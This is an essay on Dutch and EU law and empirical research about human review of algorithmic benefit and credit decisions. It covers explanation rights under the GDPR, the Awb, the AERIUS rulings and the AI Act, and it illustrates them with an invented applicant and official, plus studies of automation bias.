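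The overall figures may also hide unequal treatment. Respondents to the AP's consultation warned of selective automation bias, in which an official follows the algorithm for one group and relies on personal judgment for another. If applicants born in the Netherlands and those born elsewhere receive the same number of wrong flags, but 45 of the 50 overturned flags concern the first group, the second is getting hardly any review. The municipality would notice this only if it calculated the rates for each group separately.

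Even when officials review flags perfectly, a high override rate can mean the model is often wrong. If 300 of 1,000 flags were wrong, and officials overturned all of those and no others, the override rate would be 30%. According to the EDPS, an institution should not use a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. This is sensible if the output is close to a final decision. In risk selection, a flag should mean only that someone ought to look at the case, so 700 correct flags out of 1,000 may be a good result if a wrong flag does the applicant little harm.

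### Finding the missing errors

The municipality's computer records show the override rate, but not that 300 flags were wrong. To estimate that number, a second official can re-examine a random sample of the flags that the first official accepted. The EDPS mentions 10% as a possible sample of decision logs. In the example, this means 95 of the 950 refusals, of which about 26 would be wrong. The municipality could conclude from such a small sample only that it had made between about 180 and 340 mistaken refusals. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the review is failing. The EDPS points out that sampling usually finds errors after people have suffered the consequences, and that anyone outside the sample may never get a correction.

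Planted errors avoid this problem because the organisers know the right answer in advance. In this method, which the AP calls mystery shopping, the organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether officials notice. Airport security does something similar, using software that adds fictional threats to X-ray images and gives screeners immediate feedback. The municipality could invent twenty applicants with wrong flags. If officials overturn five of the flags, they have caught 25% of these errors. The result depends heavily on which errors the organisers plant. Smit may notice every misplaced comma and still miss a case like Jansen's, where the data are correct but the house moves have an innocent explanation.

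In the draft, the AP proposes that officials decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output, which it calls cognitive forcing. Comparing these decisions with the ones they make after seeing the output shows how much it influences them. Suppose Smit assesses 100 flagged applications with the flags and scores hidden, and would grant 35. After seeing the flags and scores, he grants only 10 of those 35, although he has learned nothing else about the applicants. The output has changed 25 decisions, which is the kind of reliance that mattered in the SCHUFA judgment. The comparison doesn't show whether his first or second decisions were better, so someone still has to check the files.

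The AP also suggests adding random cases that the algorithm did not select. If every file on his desk comes from the model, Smit has reason to assume that something is wrong with each of them. If random files are mixed in unmarked, he has to look for himself. The random files also reveal problems that the model misses. The AP recommended a random sample to the tax authority too, but to check whether a tool selects some group too often. It also expects the tax authority to show that risk selection helps find more violations than random checks alone. A municipality would do well to limit random checks to paperwork, since it would be hard to justify a home visit to someone picked at random.

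Monitoring is meant to protect officials' willingness to question an algorithm, but the AP warns that officials who feel watched may become less willing to do so openly. The municipality could reduce this risk by telling Smit what it measures and keeping the test results out of his annual appraisal.

### Jansen's application under a better procedure

In the worst version of the invented case, Smit opens Jansen's file, sees a red 82 and refuses the benefit. He has twelve minutes and only the data the model used, and his manager would want an explanation if he granted the benefit.

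The municipality could change this without replacing the model, if someone can explain what produced the score. Smit would first read Jansen's application with the score hidden, mixed in with some unflagged files, and write down a provisional conclusion. The screen would then show that the model had flagged her because of her three addresses and irregular income. He would phone her, hear about the temporary contracts, ask for copies and grant the benefit. He would record his reasons in a few lines, as he would for a refusal. He would also report the problem with house moves to the person responsible for the model, who could look for other applicants wrongly flagged for the same reason.

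Reviewing 1,000 flags takes one official 25 working days at forty flags a day, and 100 days at ten a day. The municipality would be paying for 75 extra days a year in the hope of preventing most of the 260 wrongful refusals. If it cannot spare those days, it could raise the threshold for a flag and send Smit fewer files.

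## What explanation is owed when a person is responsible for the decision?

When a person is responsible for a decision, both that person and the applicant need an explanation. Mr Smit needs one before he decides, so that he can judge the model's output and reject it if necessary. His explanation is about the model and may be technical or partly confidential. Ms Jansen needs one afterwards, so that she can check the decision and contest it. Hers is mainly about her own application and the law, and she has to be able to follow it without any training.

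The GDPR entitles Jansen to information about how the software works if it decides alone. She may lose that entitlement if Smit makes the decision, but the municipality must still give her reasons under the Awb, the Dutch administrative law act. A bank's customer does not have this additional right to reasons.

### What Smit has to know

In its 2024 advice, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) requires the official to know how the automated process works and understand how it influences the final decision. To know how the process works, Smit has to learn where the model's pattern came from, what a score of 82 means and that house moves count heavily. To understand its influence, he also has to know which files are never sent to him and what the flag has already triggered.

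The advice is less clear about how detailed this knowledge must be. In two places the AP writes that a decision is still automated if the official does not know the "precise" working of the selection rule. Nobody could literally meet that standard for a model with hundreds of weights. The AP's tax example suggests a more workable standard. In it, the official checks whether a first-time deduction really contains a beginner's mistake, which requires knowing the assumption behind the rule but not the code.

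Nobody has written down the assumptions behind a learned model's flags, so someone has to reconstruct them. A municipality could test whether its officials know enough by showing them a few flags and asking which facts would make each one wrong. An official who cannot answer has no basis for rejecting a flag, even if the work instructions allow it.

Smit's knowledge also matters to Jansen. The AP wants the public body to be able to account for the selection, so that the person selected can defend herself in court. The municipality can't tell Jansen why the model flagged her if nobody there can find out. For the court case, it would be enough for a data analyst to know the reason, but Smit needs to know it while he can still decide differently. However, an explanation may also persuade him to accept a wrong flag, and experiments on whether explanations improve review have had mixed results.

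### Information about the logic

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR govern the explanation given to the affected person. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide information on its own initiative, Article 13 when it collects data from the person and Article 14 when it gets them elsewhere. Article 15 lets the person ask for information. Under all three, the information includes whether the organisation uses automated decision-making under Article 22 and, "at least in those cases", meaningful information about the logic involved and the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

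Lawyers disagreed for years about what this meant. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi questioned the common claim that the GDPR would require an explanation of every automated decision. The preamble mentions a right to an explanation, but the articles do not use the phrase. Because Articles 13 and 14 often apply before there is any decision to explain, and Article 15 has almost the same wording, Wachter and her colleagues argued that Article 15 also required only general information about the system. On their reading, Jansen could learn that the municipality scores applicants on their address history, but not that her own three moves had raised her score.

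### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU rejected that reading on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated CK's creditworthiness too low. When CK asked how the agency had reached that result, the agency cited trade secrecy. A court in Vienna then asked the CJEU how much CK was entitled to know.

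In *Dun & Bradstreet en het recht op een uitleg*, a commentary on the judgment, Metikoš (2025) explains that, in the Court's reasoning, the right to information about the logic exists mainly so that people can use their right to contest a decision. They can do that only if they get a real explanation of how the mechanism worked and what result it produced for them. By including the result, the Court went beyond the general information that Wachter and colleagues had thought sufficient.

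The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the process does not meet that requirement. The organisation can tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. For Jansen, this could be a sentence on what her score would have been with one address instead of three.

An organisation worried about its trade secrets can submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case. National law may not automatically put trade secrets first.

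Metikoš worries that the right has little force in practice. People who cannot read a formula may know a computer scientist who can, but the Court has denied them access to that material. The procedure for trade secrets also sends requests to overworked authorities and courts, which could delay an explanation until it is useless. Delay is the stronger concern in a benefits case, because Jansen has only six weeks to object to a refusal, and Dutch administrative law has its own rules on access to technical material such as formulas.

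Organisations can also argue that an explanation would help people cheat. Metikoš mentions a Dutch case from 2024 in which the bank Bunq successfully argued that people could use an explanation to get around its fraud detection. A municipality would probably try the same argument to avoid explaining a fraud model.

### The draft guidelines of April 2026

On 21 April 2026 the AP published draft guidelines on how organisations should explain solely automated decisions. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two kinds of explanation. A general explanation covers the process, including which categories of data the organisation may use and how heavily the factors count overall. The organisation must provide it unprompted, usually before the decision, for instance on the application form. A specific explanation covers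 one person's decision and must be provided on request. It includes the data that affected the decision, their weight in this case, intermediate results such as a score, and how the data led to the outcome.

According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), a trade press report on the 31-page draft, an organisation has a month to answer a request and may take two more months if the matter is complex. To show the value of a specific explanation, the AP uses the case of a Finnish man whose loan application was automatically rejected. When he asked why, he learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. A general explanation listing "sex" and "language" among the data would hardly have told him how they affected his application.

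According to the AP, "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1" is useless to an applicant, whereas saying that the loan amount had the greatest influence is clear. The AP says organisations should avoid "may", "could" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court found too vague. Hogan Lovells reports that the AP also recommends layered explanations, in which people first see a short overview and their rights and can then click through to the details.

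For models that people cannot simply read, the AP discusses two techniques: calculating how much each factor contributed, and showing which changes would have produced a different outcome. These can give different numbers for the same case. Suppose Jansen's model gives 40 points to an applicant with one address and a steady income. Her moves add 13 points, her irregular income adds 11, the combination of the two adds another 14, and other details add 4:

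40 + 13 + 11 + 14 + 4 = 82

SHAP, a common method for calculating contributions, divides the 14 points for the combination equally between the two factors, so it attributes 20 points to the moves and 18 to the income. But if Jansen had only one address, she would lose the 13 points for the moves alone and all 14 for the combination, and her score would fall by 27, to 55. A letter that gave both 20 and 27 as the effect of her moves would be correct but very confusing. PPC Land reports that the AP cites an interdisciplinary study in which none of the available techniques explained a decision completely enough for the person to check it. Organisations may have to add context of their own.

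The AP sees no technique yet that can adequately explain large neural networks and other opaque models. Before using such a model, an organisation must find out whether it will be able to explain the decisions. Asking a language model for its reasons does not count as an explanation, because its answer describes the outcome and not how the system reached it. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes that organisations using opaque models for these decisions are unlikely to meet their duties under the GDPR.

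The draft also says that a general concern about trade secrets or cheating does not justify withholding information. An organisation with a specific reason for secrecy must still explain as much as it can, and must tell the person that it has left something out and why. By that standard, the municipality could perhaps keep its threshold of 70 secret, but it could not refuse to mention house moves just because it used the model against fraud.

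The consultation closed on 26 May 2026. In its announcement for a CPDP workshop that month, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the AP said the guidance would follow "later this year". It does not appear to have published a final version by early December, so these details could still change.

### When Smit takes the decision

The draft guidelines cover only decisions that are solely automated. In the Uber and Ola cases, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal likewise held that the right to information about the logic of a decision applies only to decisions covered by Article 22. So if Smit really judges Jansen's application, Jansen probably cannot use Article 15 to ask how the model works.

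The phrase "at least in those cases" leaves some room for another view because it suggests that there may be other cases. Metikoš notes that it could refer to automated decision-making in general. Under the European guidelines of 2018, it is good practice to give the information even when Article 22 does not apply, but Jansen cannot enforce this.

She still has the ordinary right to see her personal data. In the AP's view, this includes data that an algorithm has derived about her, so she can ask for her score of 82. She would then know that the municipality had rated her a high risk, but not why.

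In the doctoral thesis *A Legal and Technical Assessment of the Rights to Information*, Bringas Colmenarejo (2025) asks why there is a duty to explain automated decisions but not equivalent human ones. One plausible answer is that people can usually question an official but not a program. That answer works for an official who decides from the file alone, but less so for Smit, who may be unable to answer questions about the program that directed Smit's attention to one applicant rather than another.

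### Reasons under the Awb

The Awb requires every decision, whether made by a person or a computer, to rest on sound reasons, which the public body must normally state when it announces the decision. In 2017 the Council of State, the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, explained how these requirements apply to decisions that rely on software.

The case was about AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen an activity such as livestock farming deposits on protected nature areas. Public bodies used its results when deciding on permits. Opponents of the permits could see the results but could not easily check how the program had produced them. The court feared that such a decision would become a "black box" and put citizens at a disadvantage against the government.

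As Verboeket and Van den Brink summarise the ruling, a public body must disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind the software's result fully, promptly and on its own initiative, in a form that others can use. The court applied this duty to permit decisions that officials took and that were only partly automated. The duty applies whether or not personal data are involved, so it covers cases that the GDPR does not.

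A second AERIUS ruling, in 2018, made the duty easier to meet. The court distinguished data that the user enters for a particular decision from the standard data built into the program. The public body must make clear what choices it made about the case-specific data. It has to release standard data only if someone needs them for an appeal, and that person should say as precisely as possible which data they want.

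In Jansen's case, the data specific to her would be her addresses and income, and the earlier fraud investigations would be roughly comparable to standard data. The comparison is imperfect because the people who built AERIUS could state their assumptions about how nitrogen spreads, whereas the municipality's model learned its pattern from data. It is uncertain whether a court would accept a list of the most important factors as an account of that pattern. Under justice ministry guidelines, public bodies should not use algorithms that are too complex to explain reasonably, but the guidelines apply on a "comply or explain" basis.

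The AP derives three sets of questions from the AERIUS rulings: which rules the public body used and the logic behind them, why those rules are relevant, and how the public body developed and validates them. If the decision does not answer these questions sufficiently, the public body has breached its duty to give reasons.

Under the AP's condition, people must be able to learn of a risk selection and the reason for it. The municipality may withhold the reason during an investigation if disclosing it would seriously endanger its purpose. Lawmakers could allow vaguer reasons to help control fraud, but in 2024 the AP knew of no law that did. The UAVG gives public bodies a general power to restrict people's rights, but the AP considers that power invalid because it lets each body decide for itself.

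This safeguard is weakest when a check leads to no adverse decision. Suppose Smit visits Jansen at home, finds nothing wrong and grants the benefit. The AP would still want the letter to mention the selection. But Jansen has nothing to gain by objecting, so if the municipality leaves the selection out of the letter, she is unlikely to find out.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a right to explanation that covers decisions taken by people. Under Article 86, a person can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision it took on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

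High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits, and the municipality's model is probably one of them. Jansen could then ask what part her score had played even if Smit had judged her application impeccably, whereas the GDPR would give her no right to a similar explanation.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 has gaps. It covers only AI systems, so a simple program that compares savings with a legal limit falls outside it. Jansen has to ask for the explanation, and she will do so only if she knows a model was used. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and other laws can restrict it. Metikoš also asks whether courts will read Article 86 as strictly as the CJEU read the GDPR. If they do, the right might turn out to be fairly weak.

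As adopted, the AI Act made this right applicable from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since worked on postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, on which the scope of Article 86 depends. Dutch applicants would therefore be wise to rely on the Awb first.

### Does adding a person reduce the explanation?

For a decision by a public body, the position is roughly as follows.

| What Jansen can get | Software decides alone | Smit decides with the model's help |
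|---|---|---|
| Information about the logic (GDPR) | Yes | Probably not |
| Her personal data, including the score (GDPR) | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for the decision (Awb) | Yes | Yes |
| Choices, data and assumptions in the software (AERIUS) | Yes | Yes, if the result contributed to the decision |
| The role of the AI system (AI Act) | Only if the GDPR does not already provide it | Yes, on request, for a high-risk system |

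Under the GDPR, people are therefore owed less explanation when a human is involved in the decision. Dutch administrative law (the Awb) largely makes up for this in government decisions, but it does not bind banks. If a bank employee genuinely reviews a loan application, the customer may lose the right to know the logic involved, and can rely on Article 86 of the AI Act only if the bank's scoring system is high-risk AI.

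Applicants also face a problem of proof. To claim information about the logic, they have to show that the decision was solely automated, which requires knowing how the organisation made it. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal eased this problem by expecting Uber to substantiate its claim about human review, but the drivers had to go to court first. An organisation that wants to avoid giving an explanation therefore has a reason to appoint a nominal reviewer and wait to see whether anyone sues. It gains nothing by this under the Awb, which requires it to give reasons whether or not a person was involved.

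### Plans to change the Awb

In a July 2025 letter to parliament, State Secretary Van Marum summarised the sixteen responses to the government's 2024 consultation on algorithms and the Awb. A group of academics led by the law professor Anne Meuwese proposed an addition to Article 3:46, which contains the duty to give reasons. A public body that used an algorithm would have to explain in plain language which data and decision rules it had used. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom made a similar proposal.

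The association of Dutch municipalities wanted clear limits rather than open standards that the courts would have to fill in later. This is understandable, because an official who reads only that reasons must be "sound" cannot tell whether a letter has to mention a risk score. But a detailed rule could also lead officials to send every applicant the same standard paragraph, which nobody would read.

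Van Marum accepted that the transparency rules in the GDPR and the AI Act do not cover every decision involving an algorithm, and that the Awb might need changing. The letter contains no draft text but announces meetings with public bodies, legal aid lawyers and judges about what a statement of reasons must include for people to contest a decision effectively. The requirements may differ between fully automated decisions and those in which an algorithm handled only one step, such as choosing files for a check. Van Marum also wants to test layered explanations, with part in the decision letter and part online.

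A separate bill to strengthen the Awb's safeguards would change the general duty to give reasons, but it contains no rules specific to algorithms. This bill has also been slow. Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2026), the interior ministry, told the House of Representatives in June that it would revise important parts of the bill after the consultation and introduce it in stages. For now, two rulings about nitrogen are still the starting point for working out what a Dutch decision letter must include about an algorithm.

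### Justifying the decision or explaining the model

A philosophical disagreement about what Jansen is owed underlies these rules. A justification shows that the decision was right, here because her savings exceed the legal limit. An explanation of the model shows why the software gave her a score of 82. If Smit can justify the refusal without mentioning the score, it is not obvious why Jansen should also be entitled to an explanation of the model.

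The philosopher Scott Robbins comes close to saying that a justification is enough. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), he argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could cause, not on who or what makes it. Nobody needs an explanation of how software recognises a postcode on an envelope, but refusing someone a benefit requires an explanation whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

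He argues that explainable AI helps only if we already know which considerations are acceptable. To object that house moves influenced her score, Jansen must know that they should not count. But if the municipality knows which considerations should count, it can write them down as ordinary rules and no longer needs a learned model.

The catch is a good argument against using a model to decide who deserves a benefit, since the law already lists the conditions. It is a weaker argument against using one to choose which files to check, because people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones beforehand. Smit might never have thought of house moves, but could still see at once that they prove little about a cleaner on temporary contracts.

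Kate Vredenburgh's argument would entitle Jansen to a fuller explanation. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), she bases the right on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their own interests within institutions that have power over them. People need to know the rules to plan, and to notice and challenge mistakes after a decision goes against them. She therefore argues for explanations of both how the rules lead to decisions and what is supposed to justify the rules.

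On this view, Jansen needs to know that the municipality treats frequent moves as a warning sign and why it thinks this is reasonable. The argument is especially strong for social assistance, because she cannot apply to another provider. It supports explaining the selection to her even when Smit takes the final decision, since the selection determines how much scrutiny Jansen faces. It does not obviously require disclosing the full set of weights, which would do little to help her speak up for herself.

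In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that people who decide about others have duties of consideration. Roughly, a decision-maker must have good grounds for thinking that the information used is relevant, and must give it appropriate weight. An opaque model can make this impossible, because the decision-maker does not know what the output is based on. A decision-maker who fails in these duties wrongs the affected person even if that person never asks for an explanation, and a well-written letter afterwards cannot undo the wrong.

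This is the best philosophical support for requiring Smit to understand the model. A doctor who relies on a tested scanner without understanding how it works still knows what it measures and which errors it makes. Someone could argue that Smit may rely on the model in the same way, but he would need comparable evidence about it. Evidence that the model predicts fraud well on average might not show whether it works for people with temporary rental contracts.

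A justification of the outcome also does not show whether groups are treated differently. If the model flags nearly everyone in one neighbourhood, Smit may be able to justify every refusal there, while people elsewhere with the same savings receive the benefit because nobody checked them. The municipality therefore also owes some explanation of how people are selected for checks.

### Two letters to Jansen

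For the first letter, suppose that a special law allowed the municipality to let its model refuse applications, which Article 40 of the UAVG does not. The letter might read:

> We have refused your application for social assistance. A computer made this decision and no employee has looked at it. The computer compares applications with our earlier fraud investigations and gives each one a score from 0 to 100. It refuses applications that score above 70. You scored 82. Your three addresses in the past two years raised your score most, followed by your irregular income. With one address, you would have scored 55 and the computer would not have refused your application. You can ask an employee to review your application, tell us your side, and object within six weeks.

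For the second, suppose that Smit checked the application himself and found a savings account. The amounts are invented.

> I have refused your application for social assistance because you have €11,400 in savings. The limit for a single person is €8,000. I found this amount in the bank statements you sent me. You told me on the phone that €5,000 belongs to your sister, but the account is in your name and I have seen no proof. A computer model selected your application for a check, mainly because you have had three addresses in two years. You explained why you moved, and I did not count this against you. You can object within six weeks. If the €5,000 is your sister's, please send evidence of that with your objection.

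The letter about the automated decision explains the model quite well. It gives the score, the main factors and what would have changed the result. But it does not justify the refusal, because no rule on social assistance excludes people who move house often. Nor can Jansen use the information that a single address would have changed the result, since she cannot undo her moves. The letter mainly helps her see how bad the decision is, which is a good start for an objection.

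Smit's letter gives a legal limit, a fact and the evidence for it. Jansen can see that she has to prove the €5,000 is her sister's, which would leave her with €6,400 and put her under the limit. The refusal would be just as well justified without the sentences about the model, but Jansen would then not know that the municipality had profiled her, and could not ask whether it selects tenants with temporary contracts more often than homeowners.

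Smit's letter could also be untrue in a way that the computer's could not, because he may have decided to refuse her when he saw the score and looked for a respectable reason afterwards. The file might reveal this even though the letter alone would not. Verboeket and Van den Brink note that courts count relevant electronic data among the documents that a public body must provide when someone objects or appeals, unless there are compelling reasons for secrecy. Jansen could therefore ask for the score and Smit's notes. If the computer records show that Smit opened her bank statements only after writing the refusal, he will have to explain that too.

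## Do human reviewers catch the algorithm's errors?

Human reviewers catch some of an algorithm's errors, but they also accept wrong outputs in cases they would have decided correctly on their own. The share of errors they catch varies widely between studies. Reviewers seem to do best when they have information about the case that the algorithm lacks, have time to use it, and can check the output quickly.

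*Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies research on people to language models that use other software. It distinguishes two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by following incorrect advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem that the system did not flag. Mr Smit would make an error of commission if he refused Ms Jansen's application because of her score. He would make an error of omission if he approved an unflagged application without noticing a large savings account. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated output too much, can cause both. The opposite, trusting it too little, is called algorithm aversion.

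In an experiment, researchers know the right answers and can compare reviewers who saw the algorithm's output with others who did not. But participants usually know that nobody will lose an income if they get it wrong. Field studies look at real decisions, but the right answer is often unknown.

### Caseworkers and a fallible chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2025 with 125 caseworkers who help people apply for food stamps at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. They had four years of experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 also saw suggestions that appeared to come from a chatbot. The researchers had set the suggestions in advance and varied how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45.

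The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly, and those who saw suggestions answered 70%. Even the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised the caseworkers' average to 57%. But the average gain hides what happened when a suggestion was wrong. For 35 of the questions, the researchers could compare answers given with a wrong suggestion, a correct one and none at all:

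| Questions | Wrong suggestion | No suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 30% right | 75% right | 85% right |
| Medium (11) | 22% right | 54% right | 79% right |
| Hard (20) | 13% right | 22% right | 68% right |

Most caseworkers who worked without the chatbot answered the easy questions correctly, but most of those who saw a wrong suggestion from it got them wrong.

These figures also show how accurate a chatbot must be before it does more good than harm. The required share of correct suggestions is the loss from a wrong one divided by the gap between a correct and a wrong one:

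- Easy questions: (75 − 30) ÷ (85 − 30) ≈ 82%
- Hard questions: (22 − 13) ÷ (68 − 13) ≈ 16%

The calculation assumes that caseworkers follow a good chatbot and a bad one equally often, which is roughly what Gosciak and colleagues found. The caseworkers' opinion of their chatbot's accuracy was almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). The 82% is a rough figure because it is based on only four easy questions. Still, a chatbot that is right three times out of four could help caseworkers a lot with hard questions and make them worse at easy ones.

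The caseworkers also rejected good advice. Those whose chatbot was always right answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, although they could have scored 100% by copying it. Trusting the chatbot more or less overall would not have fixed both problems, because the caseworkers couldn't tell which suggestions were wrong.

The researchers had asked people not to look anything up, so participants had to judge the chatbot's suggestions from memory. They spent a median of about 37 seconds on each question, and more than a third failed a check on whether they had read the instructions carefully. An official with a manual and the applicant's file might catch more errors. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* also describes a 14-week pilot of the chatbot in real work, during which use tended to decline. Lower use limits both the mistakes caseworkers copy from the chatbot and the benefit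 they get from it.

### Can a person stop an algorithm from discriminating?

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, tested this directly in 2023. It asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

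In an earlier round, 528 real applicants had added up numbers under a time limit and decided how much borrowed money to return. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well at the sums or returned more money.

A third of the professionals decided without help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model, which used both. It strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

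Professionals given the generic model followed it as much as the others followed the fair model. Professionals who decided alone had favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it turned into discrimination against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair model did not remove the bias between nationalities.

The professionals often went against the algorithm. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But an algorithm that people mostly ignore can still do harm, since a small influence in the same direction across thousands of choices was enough to reverse the bias.

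Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that the professionals followed the generic model more often when it matched their own preferences. Their results support this conclusion less well, because the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups.

The design also made good oversight difficult. The professionals knew only six things about each applicant, all of which the generic model also used, and they could not ask questions. The design also rewarded discrimination, because the generic model predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 85%). In later interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the JRC's team for policy experiments, concluded that human oversight may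 even perpetuate discrimination. That seems right for reviewers who have no extra facts and no instruction to prevent discrimination.

### Selective adherence

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, whose research Gaudeul and colleagues build on, had already looked for such effects in the Netherlands. In three experiments published in 2023, participants made decisions about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

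In the first experiment, 605 people were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias in that sense. The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people accept advice when it fits a stereotype and question it when it does not. Participants did this whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert.

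In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed no selective adherence. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the news had made them more alert to discrimination. But the experiment had no comparison group of civil servants from before the scandal, so their training or a wish to give the socially acceptable answer could also explain the difference.

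Some evidence of selective adherence comes from outside the laboratory. Green cites Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where a law told judges to release people with low or moderate risk scores without requiring money, unless they had reason to do otherwise. Albright found that judges overrode this recommendation more often for black defendants with a moderate score than for similar white ones, so in this case the harm came from the overrides.

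### What a risk score makes people weigh

Even a correct score can distort a decision if the reviewer gives it too much weight. The score measures only the risk that a defendant will disappear, but a judge deciding on release before trial has to weigh that risk against the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports an experiment in which 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans. Seeing a risk assessment led participants to give more weight to risk in their decisions. Green and Chen warn that this shift could worsen racial disparities, even if participants' predictions become more accurate.

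The participants were not judges or loan officers, so the effect may differ in size for people who make these decisions every day. The mechanism is still plausible in a benefits office. Smit has to consider both the chance that Jansen is hiding income and what will happen to her if he wrongly refuses. His screen shows a score for the risk of fraud but no figure for the risk of eviction. An audit that looked only for wrong scores would miss this problem, because the score might be right.

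### Officials with real cases

From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Officials could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to government figures. The software therefore almost always determined the final profile. But an override rate doesn't measure how many errors officials missed, so this one doesn't prove automation bias, although people often cite it as proof. Officials could also influence the profile before the software assigned it, through the way they entered a person's answers, and this would not be recorded as an override.

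By contrast, staff at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation when the risk score it displayed was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. The staff see a score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a family. For a time, a technical fault gave the software some wrong inputs, so it displayed wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied the staff's decisions by comparing the displayed scores with the ones the software should have shown.

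This is probably the most encouraging field evidence on human review. The staff did not know about the fault, so they could not simply have been distrusting the software while it was faulty. But they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which would often have conflicted with a score based on wrong inputs. A flaw in the model itself would be harder to notice. If a model treats house moves as a sign of fraud, a reviewer who compares Jansen's score with her data will find no discrepancy.

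A newer study of the same kind of work, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), suggests that attention depends on the score. In verbatim transcripts of their discussions, caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. On that pattern, a mistaken score of 55 for Jansen might do no harm because Smit would ignore it, but a mistaken 95 could dominate the conversation. An average rate of agreement combines these situations, so it doesn't describe either one well.

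### Reviewing text written by a language model

Officials increasingly review a draft or a written recommendation rather than a number. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, ran a trial with eight Colorado adjudicators, who decide unemployment claims. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, the adjudicator sends them questions. In some weeks the adjudicators wrote these questions alone, and in others they edited a language model's draft. They worked on 200 old claims and produced 788 drafts. Six senior colleagues compared the drafts without knowing which ones the model had helped write.

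All eight adjudicators rated the tool useful, wanted to use it, and considered it important to edit its drafts. But the questions written with the tool were no better overall, and writing them took only four seconds less on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In complex cases, the time spent on editing cancelled out the time saved. The average number of questions rose from 3.8 to 4.3.

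Two adjudicators said the tool often pointed them to topics they would have missed, and they wrote clearly better questions with it. Without the tool, their drafts had been weaker than their colleagues'. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the idea that a reviewer with less to contribute gains more from a good draft.

Magesh and colleagues did not plant mistakes in the drafts, so their trial measures the quality of the finished text but not how many errors the editors caught. Trials can also make human review look better than it is in the office. In this one, the senior colleagues preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote unaided to the ones originally sent in the same cases, by 56% to 26%. The participants may have been better than average, less rushed, or more careful because someone was watching.

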